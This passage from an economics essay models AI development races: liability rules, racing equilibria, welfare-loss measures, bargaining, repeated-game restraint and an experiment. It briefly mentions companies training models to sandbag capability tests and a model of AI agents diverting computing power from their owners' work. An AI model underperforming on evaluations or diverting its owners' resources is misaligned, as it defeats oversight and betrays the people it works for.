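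Suppose an unsafe system causes a harm of 10, the consumer benefit is 1, and a test catches 80 percent of unsafe systems. Society should accept early release if the chance that the system is unsafe is below 20 percent. A firm with a liability of 5 will use the same cutoff. With a liability of 2, it will release early if that chance is below 38 percent. With full liability of 10, its cutoff will be 11 percent, which is too cautious, because it would pay for all the harm while collecting only half the benefit.

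Choi and colleagues then add a second firm. If both firms release, they split the market equally. If only one releases in the first period and its system proves safe, it keeps a share k of the market when the other joins, where k is more than one half. An early firm might keep this advantage because data from its users improves its product, because its AI helps build the next version, or because customers find it hard to switch. The firms' systems may also share faults, since developers build many AI systems on similar foundations.

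Suppose that each system has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe, liability is 1 and an early firm keeps 80 percent of the market. The two systems are either both safe or both unsafe, and the test is perfect. Early release then reveals nothing that the test would not, and on average it loses money in the first period. The firms' payoffs are:

| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
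| **Firm waits** | 0.225 | 0.09 |
| **Firm releases early** | 0.26 | 0.175 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both firms release early, although each would do better if both waited. Choi and colleagues call the result a race to the bottom.

With a perfect test, whether the firms release early depends on two amounts. A firm that releases early and alone expects to lose λL − (1 − λ) in the first period, which is 0.1 here. Its expected gain from getting ahead is k − 1/2 times the chance that both systems are safe, a product of 0.135 here. If the gain exceeds the loss, each firm will release early whatever the other does. If the gain is less than half the loss, both will wait. If it is between half the loss and the full loss, a firm will release early only if it expects its rival to do so, because the two would then split the first-period loss.

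If the systems' faults are unrelated, the chance that both are safe falls from 45 to 20 percent, and the gain from getting ahead falls to 0.061. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which each firm gets 0.349 if both wait and 0.299 if both release early. Choi and colleagues attribute the early releases in this case to "fear of missing out". When the systems are similar, a firm with a safe product is more likely to face a rival that also has one, which makes a head start more valuable and a race to the bottom more likely.

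When the test is imperfect, firms can also wait too long. Suppose the systems are again either both safe or both unsafe, but they have a 60 percent chance of being unsafe, the test catches only 75 percent of unsafe systems, and an early firm keeps 60 percent of the market.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm waits** | 0.069 | 0.16 |
| **Firm releases early** | 0.04 | 0.1 |

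Each developer now wants the other to release first and reveal whether the technology is safe. Both wait and get 0.069 each, although each would get 0.1 if they released together. This is also a prisoner's dilemma, but here the developers would jointly benefit from going faster.

Society shares that interest only if an unsafe system does little enough harm. If consumers gain 1 from a safe system and an unsafe one causes harm of 2, early release by both firms would also increase total welfare. But if the harm is more than about 2.4, total welfare is higher when both wait. An agreement to release early would then be a Pareto improvement for the two firms but a loss for society. Choi and colleagues show more generally that if the harm is large enough and the two periods count equally, society does best when no firm releases early.

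The case for releasing early to learn also depends on being able to withdraw an unsafe system after one period. If the harm were permanent, the firms could not use what they learned to prevent it, and the argument that they wait too long would be much weaker.

When liability equals one period's profit and early release loses money on average, firms tend to release too early when the chance of an unsafe system is lower and too late when it is higher. If that chance is above about 73 percent, neither firm releases early, whether they compete or coordinate.

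Because the joint and social optima are different benchmarks, Choi and colleagues propose correcting firms' incentives in two steps. A government would first set liability at D/(1 + C), so that the firms' joint interest matched society's. It would then address the race itself by reducing the advantage of being first, encouraging more varied systems or regulating releases directly. In the first of the two tables above, a liability of 1 equals D/(1 + C) if consumers gain C = 1 and the harm is D = 2, yet both firms still release early.

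A higher liability could sometimes serve both purposes. In that example, a liability above 1.31 would make waiting the better choice whatever the rival did. It would not discourage any safe release in the second period, because the perfect test would have caught every unsafe system. With an imperfect test, the extra liability could make firms too cautious later.

### Racing towards an expected loss

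In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn assume that each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety. Spending more on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first but leaves less for preventing a catastrophe. An earlier version, *Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026), explains that each firm's completion date is partly random and that the chance of catastrophe depends on the ratio of speed to safety at the firm that finishes first. A catastrophe imposes a large loss on every firm. If there is no catastrophe, the winner takes the prize.

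A simplified version shows how racing can lead to a loss for firms. Suppose a firm's chance of winning is proportional to the share of its budget it spends on speed. If it wins, the chance of catastrophe equals that share. The prize is worth 1, a catastrophe costs each firm 1, and delay costs nothing. With n firms, each spends a share (n − 1)/(3n − 1) on speed in equilibrium.

| Number of firms | Share spent on speed, and chance of catastrophe | Expected payoff to each firm |
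|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 percent | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25 percent | 0 |
| 4 | 27 percent | −0.09 |
| 10 | 31 percent | −0.24 |

Three firms is the critical market size in this version. With more than three, each firm expects a net loss when somebody reaches AGI, but keeps racing. If one of four firms dropped out, the other three would still have a 25 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the firm that left would have no chance of the prize. Its expected payoff would fall from −0.09 to −0.25. Dziuda writes in a 2026 article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". All four would be better off if they dropped out together, because each would then get 0.

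Rising danger may also make people less willing to pay for safety. Tan cites Growiec and Prettner (2025), who found that greater existential risk makes people more impatient, so they invest less in reducing that risk.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that dividing the same industry resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the chance of catastrophe once AGI arrives. This appears to conflict with Polborn's earlier finding that two competitors are generally the worst case. The results differ because a reckless developer in Polborn's model can cause a catastrophe whether or not it wins, while in the AGI model a firm's recklessness causes one only if that firm wins. Each firm in a crowded AGI race is less likely to win, so it is also less likely to suffer from its own lack of caution. To judge whether mergers would make a race safer, an analyst therefore has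 to find out whether the losers can also cause a catastrophe.

Giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival of AGI forward, but whether it raises or lowers the chance of catastrophe depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. The Harris School of Public Policy reports that extra resources may make development safer when there are few competitors, because firms can then spend more on both safety and speed. Countries also want to stop a rival from winning, which gives them another reason to hurry. Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita find that firms go faster than is socially optimal, however many there are.

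### What a request for regulation reveals

A firm in such a race can gain by committing to more caution. In the simplified version with two firms, each spends 20 percent of its budget on speed and expects a payoff of 0.20. If one could bind itself to spend only 10 percent, the other would cut its own share to about 15 percent. The committed firm would get 0.22 and its rival 0.38. Both gain, but the rival gains much more, so each would prefer the other to make the commitment. The commitment has to be binding because, once the rival slowed down, the committed firm would do better to raise its share to about 18 percent.

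A rule that binds both firms avoids this problem. If both spent 10 percent on speed, each would get 0.35. Bueno de Mesquita argues that a firm may therefore call for industry-wide rules out of self-interest rather than "public-minded restraint". A chief executive who warns about AGI, invests heavily in building it and asks the government to regulate it may be acting consistently. Continuing to race is the firm's best response to its rivals, but the firm would be better off under a common limit.

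Such a request is some evidence that the race is inefficient for the firm making it, but much weaker evidence about how strict the rule should be. In the two-developer example, the developers would most like a speed limit of 1/2. They would oppose a limit of 1/4 even where that is the social optimum, so their opposition to a stricter limit would not show that it was too strict. A regulator who adopted the limit the developers asked for would end the harm they do to one another but leave the public facing a 50 percent chance of disaster.

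## Measuring the welfare lost to racing

A finding of Pareto-inefficiency doesn't show how much a race wastes, and the amount matters because intervention has costs. In the two-developer example, slowing down to the joint optimum gains each developer only 0.028, so if inspections cost each of them 0.03, both would do better to keep racing. But slowing down also cuts the public's expected loss by 0.167, far more than the inspections cost.

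### Differences and ratios

The welfare loss is total welfare at the social optimum minus total welfare in equilibrium. The developers' joint loss is their combined welfare at their joint optimum minus their combined welfare in equilibrium. In the two-developer example, the joint loss is 0.056.

Computer scientists more often use a ratio called the *price of anarchy*. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) defines it by comparing the worst equilibrium with the best possible outcome. For payoffs, a common version divides welfare at the optimum by welfare in the worst equilibrium, so a ratio of 1 means no welfare is lost. For the two developers, the ratio is 0.5/0.444, or 1.125.

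Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, also describe the *price of stability*, which uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst. The two ratios differ in a stag hunt. In the RAND example where acceleration costs each country 3, each country gets 6 if both stay at the baseline pace and 3 if both accelerate. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the price of anarchy is 2 and the price of stability is 1. An upper limit on the price of anarchy is useful because it holds whichever equilibrium the developers reach, but Roughgarden points out that it means little if they never reach one.

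### Where the ratio misleads

Roughgarden's definition requires a measure of welfare that is never negative, but welfare can easily be negative in a dangerous race. The next table shows the two-developer example with different public losses from a disaster.

| Public's loss in a disaster | Welfare from racing | Welfare at the social optimum | Ratio | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.444 | 0.5 | 1.125 | 0.056 |
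| 0.6 | 0.044 | 0.245 | 5.5 | 0.201 |
| 0.66 | 0.004 | 0.224 | 50.5 | 0.220 |
| 1 | −0.222 | 0.125 | −0.56 | 0.347 |

When the public's loss rises from 0.6 to 0.66, the welfare loss grows by a tenth but the ratio grows ninefold, because welfare from racing is close to zero. *Cities at Play* (2026), a study of how people choose neighbourhoods, gives an example where the ratio tends to infinity for the same reason. The race in the last row is the most harmful of the four, but its ratio is negative and has no useful meaning.

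The ratio also depends on income unrelated to the race. Suppose each developer earns an extra 1 from an older product, whatever happens. The developers' ratio falls from 1.125 to 1.02, but they still lose 0.056 by racing. Shilov, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy*, show the same problem in road traffic. Adding a stretch of road that every driver must use changes the ratio without changing anyone's choice of route. They suggest measuring from a meaningful reference point, such as the cost at which a traveller would stay at home. For a race, the reference point could be a world in which nobody builds the technology.

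The measured loss also depends on the units used for each player's payoffs. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) gives a game in which tripling one player's payoffs leaves the equilibrium unchanged but moves the ratio from 3/2 to 13/8. If the players' gains are multiplied instead of added, the ratio stays at 9/4. But this works only if everyone gains relative to the reference point, and a race may leave bystanders worse off than they would be without the technology. Measuring the loss as a difference instead of a ratio doesn't remove the dependence on units. Anyone who adds up payoffs has to justify treating a point for one party as equal to a point for another.

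A small loss can also be hard to correct. Apt and Schäfer measure this difficulty as the smallest share of total welfare that each player would have to receive, on top of its own payoff, for the optimum to become an equilibrium. In the opening illustration, with a one-quarter chance of disaster, mutual safety is worth 118 to the two developers and racing is worth 102, a ratio of only 1.16. Yet each developer would need a bonus of about 1.5 times their combined payoff to keep choosing safety.

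### The value of a month and the racing hurdle

Gan puts numbers on a race between three AI laboratories. It runs through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. Safety research gets 5 percent and customers get the rest. A laboratory's expected payoff is

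e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + pΠ).

H is the cumulative hazard from all three laboratories, and e^(−H) is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. T is the number of months a given laboratory takes to finish, and r is a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month. B is what each laboratory keeps if there is no catastrophe, Π is a prize worth three times B, and p is the given laboratory's chance of winning it. A one-year lead over two rivals who are level with each other raises p from 33 to 55 percent.

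Slower research gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it also adds months spent with dangerous systems. Gan calls the net effect the *value of a month*, the amount by which one more month of delay lowers H. A value of 1 percent means H falls by 0.01. The *hurdle* is the lowest value at which a laboratory will accept the delay.

Finishing a month sooner is worth 0.25 percent to a racing laboratory because of discounting, and another 2.5 percent because it improves the odds of winning the prize. That makes 2.75 percent. But the laboratory counts only a third of the hazard that its research adds, so it will wait only if a month lowers the hazard by three times as much, or about 8.3 percent. With N laboratories, the racing hurdle is

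Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where κ measures how strongly a lead improves the odds and π is the prize's share of everything at stake, here one half. Under a common rule the laboratories finish together, so hurrying wins nobody the prize. They also count the whole hazard, and their hurdle is only 0.25 percent.

The value of a month is 8.3 percent when the laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, and it falls as they slow down. Racing laboratories therefore stay at 50 percent, while laboratories under the common rule keep slowing until a month is worth only 0.25 percent. This explains the difference described earlier between an 18-month takeoff with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe and a 69-month takeoff with a 5.8 percent chance. By the payoff formula, racing laboratories can expect 24 percent of what an instant and safe arrival would bring them, compared with 79 percent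 under the common rule. Their joint loss from racing is 55 percent of the stake, and the payoff under the common rule is 3.3 times as large.

More laboratories make the race faster. Two would spend 11 percent on research and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, while four would spend the maximum of 95 percent and face an 81 percent chance. Gan also considers what would happen if every laboratory published its capability findings at once. Each laboratory's research would then advance all of them equally, so none could get ahead and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real releases are late and incomplete, and they also reach foreign rivals, which the model ignores.

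### How much the contest explains

The racing hurdle is higher than the common hurdle because the laboratories compete for a prize and because each ignores two thirds of the hazard it creates. Gan removes one cause at a time to see how much each matters.

| | Research share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Race** | 50 percent | 75 percent |
| **No contest, but each laboratory counts a third of its hazard** | 0.33 percent | 12 percent |
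| **Contest, but each laboratory counts all of its own hazard** | 3.1 percent | 33 percent |
| **Common rule** | 0.06 percent | 6 percent |

Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 of a possible 69 percentage points, so the contest seems to explain 91 percent of the gap. If the laboratories first start counting all of their own hazard, removing the contest afterwards closes only 39 percent of the gap. The average of the two figures is 65 percent. The order matters so much because the two causes multiply. When a laboratory counts only a third of its hazard, every reason to hurry, including the prize, becomes three times as strong.

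One laboratory can't achieve much by slowing down alone. If it cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the common rule would achieve. Rivals slow in response only if the prize is large enough. With three laboratories and a small initial slowdown, the prize must be more than three times what each laboratory keeps anyway.

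The White House accord sets no limit on speed. In the model, it leaves the racing hurdle at 8.3 percent, so the race continues at the same pace. Audits could still lead laboratories to do more safety research. But Gan finds that if each devoted 25 percent of its computing power to safety, they would raise their capability research to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6 percent. If they devoted the same share to safety under a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1 percent. If audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would undo 26 to 34 percent of the improvement.

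### What the figures rest on

The model's results of 69 months and 5.8 percent depend on inputs of 18 months and 75 percent, which come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 set of proposals for regulating American AI companies. The paper gives these inputs "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain how fast takeoff will be and how difficult alignment is. It also guesses that good regulation could reduce the danger to 40 percent. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, and uses it to calculate how quickly safety research makes AI less dangerous. The case for slowing down depends on this progress in safety, because without it delay would only prolong the danger, and even laboratories under a common rule would not slow down.

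The 50 percent research share is also an assumption, because Gan chooses κ, the strength of the contest, so that racing laboratories will pick that share. The model therefore isn't evidence that laboratories race this hard. If they do, then in the model discounting and the ignored hazard can explain only 0.75 of the 8.3 percent hurdle, and something else, possibly the contest, must explain the rest. If κ were fitted to a research share of 25 percent, the danger from racing would fall to 66 percent. If κ stayed the same and the prize were a quarter of the total stake instead of half, the danger would be 49 percent.

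No value of κ produces a 50 percent research share if a full-speed takeoff would last less than about 13 months, or if the chance of catastrophe is below about 11.8 percent. In a shorter takeoff, the same total danger is spread over fewer months, so each extra month of exposure does more harm, and a laboratory would do better either to slow almost to a stop or to go as fast as possible. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, a month of delay is worth only 0.63 percent, so laboratories would go faster than the assumed pace even with no prize to win. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give medians of 5 to 10 percent. Gan argues that the danger should be higher than that in a full-speed takeoff, which is reasonable, but readers who accept the survey figures cannot use the model's main results.

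### From the laboratories' loss to society's

The common rule is the laboratories' joint optimum, not society's. It is so slow partly because the laboratories lose only 0.25 percent of their stake for each month of delay. Society could lose more, for example if people died waiting for new medicines. The table uses the relationship between speed and danger in Gan's model to show the best common pace for different losses from delay.

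| Loss from each month of delay | Best research share | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 percent (the laboratories) | 0.06 percent | 69 months | 6 percent |
| 0.75 percent | 0.33 percent | 55 months | 12 percent |
| 2.75 percent | 3.1 percent | 37 months | 33 percent |
| 5 percent | 11 percent | 28 months | 53 percent |
| 8.3 percent | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |

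The racing pace would be right for a society that lost 8.3 percent of everything at stake with each month of delay, or about 63 percent over a year. That rate seems far too high, but a loss of 1 or 2 percent a month is easier to imagine and would justify a much faster pace than the laboratories' own optimum. The table also assumes that a catastrophe would destroy only the gains from the technology. If it would also destroy what people already have, the best pace is slower than the table shows.

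### Observing a real race and reporting a range

An analyst estimating the loss in a real race would need to know how developers divide their resources, how far research speeds up the technology's arrival, and what a lead is worth. They would also need to know how much users lose from delay and how much a month of delay changes the danger.

Companies already know what share of their computing power goes to each use. The AI Futures Project proposes that outside auditors check these shares from inside the companies, and that governments measure the capabilities of unreleased models. Companies might train their models to do badly on the tests, but the group thinks auditors could probably detect this. One can also estimate the commercial value of a lead today from how customers and revenue shift when a rival releases a better product, though a lead at the end of takeoff might be worth much more.

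Nobody can measure the danger in this way, because no such catastrophe has happened. The AI Futures Project would estimate it by averaging the judgements of several independent assessors. Calculating the welfare loss also requires an estimate of how much each month of delay reduces the danger.

Pinter faced a similar lack of data in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), which models AI agents that divert computing power from the work their owners want. Pinter therefore asked leading AI models for plausible values. The AI models' central answers implied that agents would divert relatively little and that the risk of a common loss would add little to this, while their adverse scenarios implied much greater losses. Pinter acknowledges that these answers are not measurements, but reporting both cases shows how much the conclusion depends on the inputs.

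Even with known inputs, there may be several equilibria, so Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, calculate limits that hold for all of them. In their model, two firms advance a technology until they choose to stop, and the danger depends on how far the leader has gone. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, they will go at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a firm that always expects its rival to stop immediately.

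Suppose the firms divide a market of fixed size, a one-year lead gives a firm 55 percent of it, and the yearly hazard rises by 2 percentage points with each year of development. The lower and upper limits on when the firms stop are then about 3.4 and 5 years, and the chance of disaster is between 11 and 22 percent. Since the market doesn't grow, the firms as a group get nothing in return for this risk. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, the upper limit no longer holds, and they may never stop.

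A range is most useful when the analyst also says where the decision would change. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe from racing instead of 75 percent. The common rule then lowers the danger by 21 percentage points instead of 69, and the contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap if it is counted first and 20 percent if it is counted second. By the payoff formula, the laboratories' joint loss from racing falls from 55 to about 14 percent of the stake. If running the common rule cost 20 percent of the stake, the laboratories should want it when the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent and refuse it when the chance is 25 percent. Reporting only the average loss, about 35 percent, would make the rule look worthwhile in both cases.

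## Checking whether developers would restrain themselves

A large loss from racing doesn't by itself show that a government has to act, because if every developer would gain from restraint, each has a reason to look for a way to bring it about. They might sign a contract, hold back for fear of retaliation, or make pledges that would hurt them to break. Most of the equilibria calculated so far leave out these possibilities because they come from models in which each developer chooses once and alone.

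### Bargaining over speed

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that the people affected by an externality can bargain over it. If bargaining costs nothing and the law settles who has the right to do what, they will agree on the arrangement that creates the most value. Who holds the right affects only who pays whom. Coase considered costless bargaining unrealistic and used it to show how much the outcome depends on bargaining costs.

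If a disaster in the two-developer example also causes the public a loss of 1, the social optimum is for each developer to go at speed 1/4. If the developers have the right to race, slowing from 2/3 to 1/4 lowers their combined payoff by 0.069 and the public's expected loss by 0.417, so the public could pay them to slow down. If the public has the right to forbid the technology, the developers would together earn 0.375 at speed 1/4 and impose an expected loss of 0.25 on the public, so they could buy permission. Both bargains lead to speed 1/4.

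Real races don't meet most of the conditions for such a bargain. The public is too large and scattered to negotiate, so the developers can at best agree among themselves on their joint optimum of 1/2. They also need a way to enforce the agreement, because a developer that keeps to 1/2 while its rival goes at 3/4 gets only 0.188, less than it would get from racing. If the developers are states, no higher court can punish cheating. Courts can enforce an agreement between firms, but only if the firms' speeds can be measured.

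If developers have the right to demand payment for slowing down, outsiders have a reason to start racing so that they can be paid to stop. A developer can also exaggerate its losses from restraint, which others can't easily verify, and demand so much that the bargain fails.

The law may prevent firms from making the bargain. In September 2026, Amodei conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted a waiver from American antitrust law. Within a week, according to Vanderpool (2026), plaintiffs had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies had made an illegal deal to slow development and that this would reduce the value of paid subscriptions.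 A government could remove this legal obstacle without setting the speed of development, but it would then have to make sure that the firms weren't bargaining at their customers' expense.

### Repeating the race

Developers who interact repeatedly may restrain themselves without a contract. Suppose the two developers in the example choose new speeds every round, and a disaster wipes out only that round's payoff. Suppose also that both go at speed 1/2 until either goes faster, and then both go at 2/3 in every later round.

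A developer that keeps to 1/2 gets 0.25 every round. If it cheats, its best speed is 3/4, which yields 0.281 once and 0.222 in every later round. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of a point received next round. Restraint is worth keeping up when

0.25 / (1 − δ) ≥ 0.281 + 0.222δ / (1 − δ),

which holds when δ is at least 9/17, or about 0.53. Cheating gains 0.031 now and loses 0.028 a round afterwards, so a developer doesn't have to be very patient to prefer restraint.

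Less patient developers can still sustain some of it. To hold a common speed x between 1/2 and 2/3, they need a discount factor of at least

9(2/3 − x) / (10/3 − x).

At a speed of 0.6, this is 0.22 and each developer would get 0.24, more than half of what it could gain from the joint optimum.

Restraint is harder to sustain when cheating takes longer to detect. If a developer can go at 3/4 for k rounds before its rival notices, the discount factor δ must satisfy δ^k ≥ 9/17. This requires a δ of at least 0.73 for two rounds and 0.95 for twelve. A known final round is worse. No threat can restrain anyone in that round, so both developers race in it whatever has happened before. They then have nothing to lose by racing in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. An uncertain ending does less damage. With a discount factor of 0.9, restraint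 at 1/2 survives as long as the chance that any given round is the last is below 41 percent.

If a disaster would end the race for good, each developer would slow down to protect its own future payoffs, from 0.67 to 0.54 with a discount factor of 0.9. But the joint optimum would fall further, from 0.5 to 0.24. Sustaining it would take a discount factor of about 0.89 instead of 0.53, because the threat of future racing is weaker when a disaster might end the race first.

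### Pacing and racing

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study restraint between two firms when a disaster would be permanent. Each firm can change its speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). The safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a speed g between 0 and 1. Once the leading firm is past the threshold, there is a risk of disaster, which can grow with the firm's distance from the threshold. If the firm pauses, the risk remains until the threshold catches up.

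They compare two strategies. A racing firm always goes at full speed. A firm that follows the pacing strategy acts according to its position:

- If it is behind its rival, it goes at full speed until it catches up.
- If it is ahead, it does whatever is most profitable given that its rival is catching up. This may mean waiting at once, racing for a while and then waiting, or racing forever.
- If the firms are level, it races up to the safety threshold and then advances at speed g. If both are a little above the threshold, it pauses until safety catches up. If they are far above it, it races.

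Suppose the firms are level and exactly at the threshold, and the hazard above it is a constant λ. Profits grow at the rate α − β when both firms race and g(α − β) when both pace. With r as the discount rate, each firm's future profits, measured in years of current profit, are worth

- pacing: 1 / [r − g(α − β)]
- racing: 1 / [r − (α − β) + λ]

Pacing therefore pays both firms at least as much as racing when

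λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth that the firms give up together by pacing. Both firms racing remains an equilibrium until λ exceeds a higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, which is the growth that a leading firm gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. Between the two cutoffs, the danger is greater than the firms' joint gain from speed but smaller than the loss to a firm that slows down alone.

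For example, if α = 0.3, β = 0.2, r = 0.15 and g = 0.5, with time in years, the cutoffs are 5 and 15 percent a year.

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 14.3 | 10 | Racing |
| 10 percent | 6.7 | 10 | Racing and pacing |
| 20 percent | 4 | 10 | Pacing |

If the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh keep the same cutoffs but replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the growing hazard.

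In the first row, no threat of later punishment can sustain permanent pacing, because a firm that races gets at least the racing payoff whatever its rival does. Racing suits the firms but perhaps nobody else. Two well-informed firms would accept a hazard of 2 percent a year, which adds up to an 18 percent chance of disaster over ten years.

The middle row resembles a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh use their own numerical example to show why a firm can't escape racing by acting alone. If a firm that is slightly ahead and at the threshold waits for its rival before racing, it earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. Waiting earns less because the firm gives up its lead for only a short period of safety.

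Even where pacing is an equilibrium, firms won't pace from every starting point. If level firms in the example are already above the threshold and face a hazard of 10 percent, they will wait for safety to catch up only if this takes less than about 3.2 years. At 20 percent, they will wait up to 5.2 years. If safety is further behind, both would rather keep racing than wait while exposed to the hazard. An agreement to pace is therefore easier to keep if it starts early.

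Faster progress in safety also favours pacing. If safety advanced at 80 percent of full speed instead of half, the cutoffs would fall to 2 and 6 percent. The model takes this progress as given, but Amodei doubts that time alone produces it. He writes that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about the dangers of later AI systems from the weak ones available then. On that view, g was close to zero in 2023, and pacing has become worthwhile partly because the technology has become more dangerous.

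Pacing isn't always best for the firms, either. When the hazard lies between the two cutoffs and r + λ is less than α, as in the middle row, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium that gives both firms a higher payoff than pacing does. The firms take turns developing ahead of the threshold. Each profits from its time in the lead, and both accept some danger that pacing would avoid.

### Hidden capabilities

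When firms start level at the threshold, pacing is an equilibrium whenever it is worth at least as much as racing, so there is so far no region in which both would do better by pacing but pacing isn't an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh extend this result to a wide range of profit functions, provided that the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. The firms pace until either one stops, then race forever.

The result depends on each firm seeing the other's actions immediately. Fudenberg and Koh relax this by adding a lag, L, between developing a model internally and deploying it. Rivals see the model only when it is deployed, which is also when the model starts to earn profits and create danger. A firm that secretly switches to full speed therefore builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond. Joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag. Pacing still fails below the lower cutoff and survives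 above the upper one. Between the cutoffs, it survives only if the lag is no longer than a limit, L*. The next table gives this limit for the illustration.

| Yearly hazard | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 percent | 9.5 | 10 | 6 months |
| 6 percent | 9.1 | 10 | 12 months |
| 8 percent | 7.7 | 10 | 3.1 years |
| 10 percent | 6.7 | 10 | 5.8 years |

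When the hazard lies between the cutoffs and the lag exceeds L*, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can trust the other to do it. This fully meets the criterion for intervention, because encouragement and trust aren't enough. With a hazard of 6 percent and a lag of 18 months, for example, an intervention has to shorten the lag or penalise secret development.

In this illustration, the firms lose little in the cases where secrecy matters most. With a lag of a year, pacing breaks down only if the hazard is below about 6 percent, and at those levels pacing would have been worth at most a tenth more than racing. At a hazard of 10 percent, each firm loses a third of its value by racing, but pacing would break down only with a lag of almost six years. The loss to the public could be much larger in both cases, since Fudenberg and Koh's firms count only their own profits. The calculation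 also does not cover a third developer that ignores the arrangement, or firms that disagree about the hazard.

### Whether danger restrains racers

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that developers stop racing when the danger is great enough. Tan's model leads to nearly the opposite conclusion. In it, two players each decide whether to deploy a finished technology, and even the prospect of an enormous shared disaster deters neither player from deploying.

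Part of the disagreement is about what "danger" means. Tan's conclusion is about the size of the loss, which both players suffer equally, while Fudenberg and Koh vary the likelihood of disaster. That likelihood also matters in Tan's model, because a higher chance of disaster makes the winner's prize less certain. In the earlier numerical case, cutting the chance that the technology works from 80 to 40 percent doubles the value at which players prefer to lead, from 12.5 to 25.

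The models differ more deeply in what happens after one side holds back. In Tan's model, the rival deploys and the danger is the same as before. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that drops back makes its rival the leader. The rival then controls the danger by itself, and above the upper cutoff it would rather wait than race on alone, so each firm can rely to some extent on the other's wish to survive. Tan's players can't, because each expects that if it hesitates, the other will deploy immediately.

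The two models agree more closely when the hazard lies between the cutoffs. In that range, a firm that expects its rival to race regardless will race too. Whether danger restrains a real race therefore depends on whether the leader is far enough ahead to slow down safely for a while and can reverse its decision later, and whether each side can see what the other is doing. Tan's pessimism fits two developers that are equally far along and ready to deploy something irreversible, but it fits less well when a leader is months ahead and can see its rival catching up.

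### Restraint in an experiment

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave in a repeated race. They paired participants. In each round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Every race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

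Participants who won or tied also risked a setback. The risk grew with their share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference, and unsafe choices were common even in the 90 percent group. People's attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that both the maximum risk and people's attitudes to risk would affect choices.

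They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. In the fullest versions of the analysis, an opponent's unsafe choice in one round raised a participant's odds of choosing unsafely in the next by about 80 to 90 percent. There was weaker evidence that participants who were further ahead were less likely to turn unsafe after both had played safe. This effect was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for first-round choices (p = 0.048, against 0.113 without them). Participants who began with unsafe choices also tended to keep making them.

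Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population with four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that respond to the opponent's last choice, one starting safe and the other unsafe. With their standard settings, the always-unsafe strategy did best when the maximum risk was 10 percent, the responsive strategy that starts unsafe at 60 percent, and the one that starts safe at 90 percent. But the settings that best fitted the experiment include a lot of noise in players' choices.

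In theory, restraint lasts because each developer responds to what the other does, and so must expect retaliation if it cheats. The experiment suggests that people do respond this way, but that the same habit can keep a race unsafe once it has started badly. It doesn't test whether a shared disaster restrains anyone, because a setback hurt only the participant who had taken the risk. The participants also weren't firms, which have boards and years to plan.

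### Pledges with penalties

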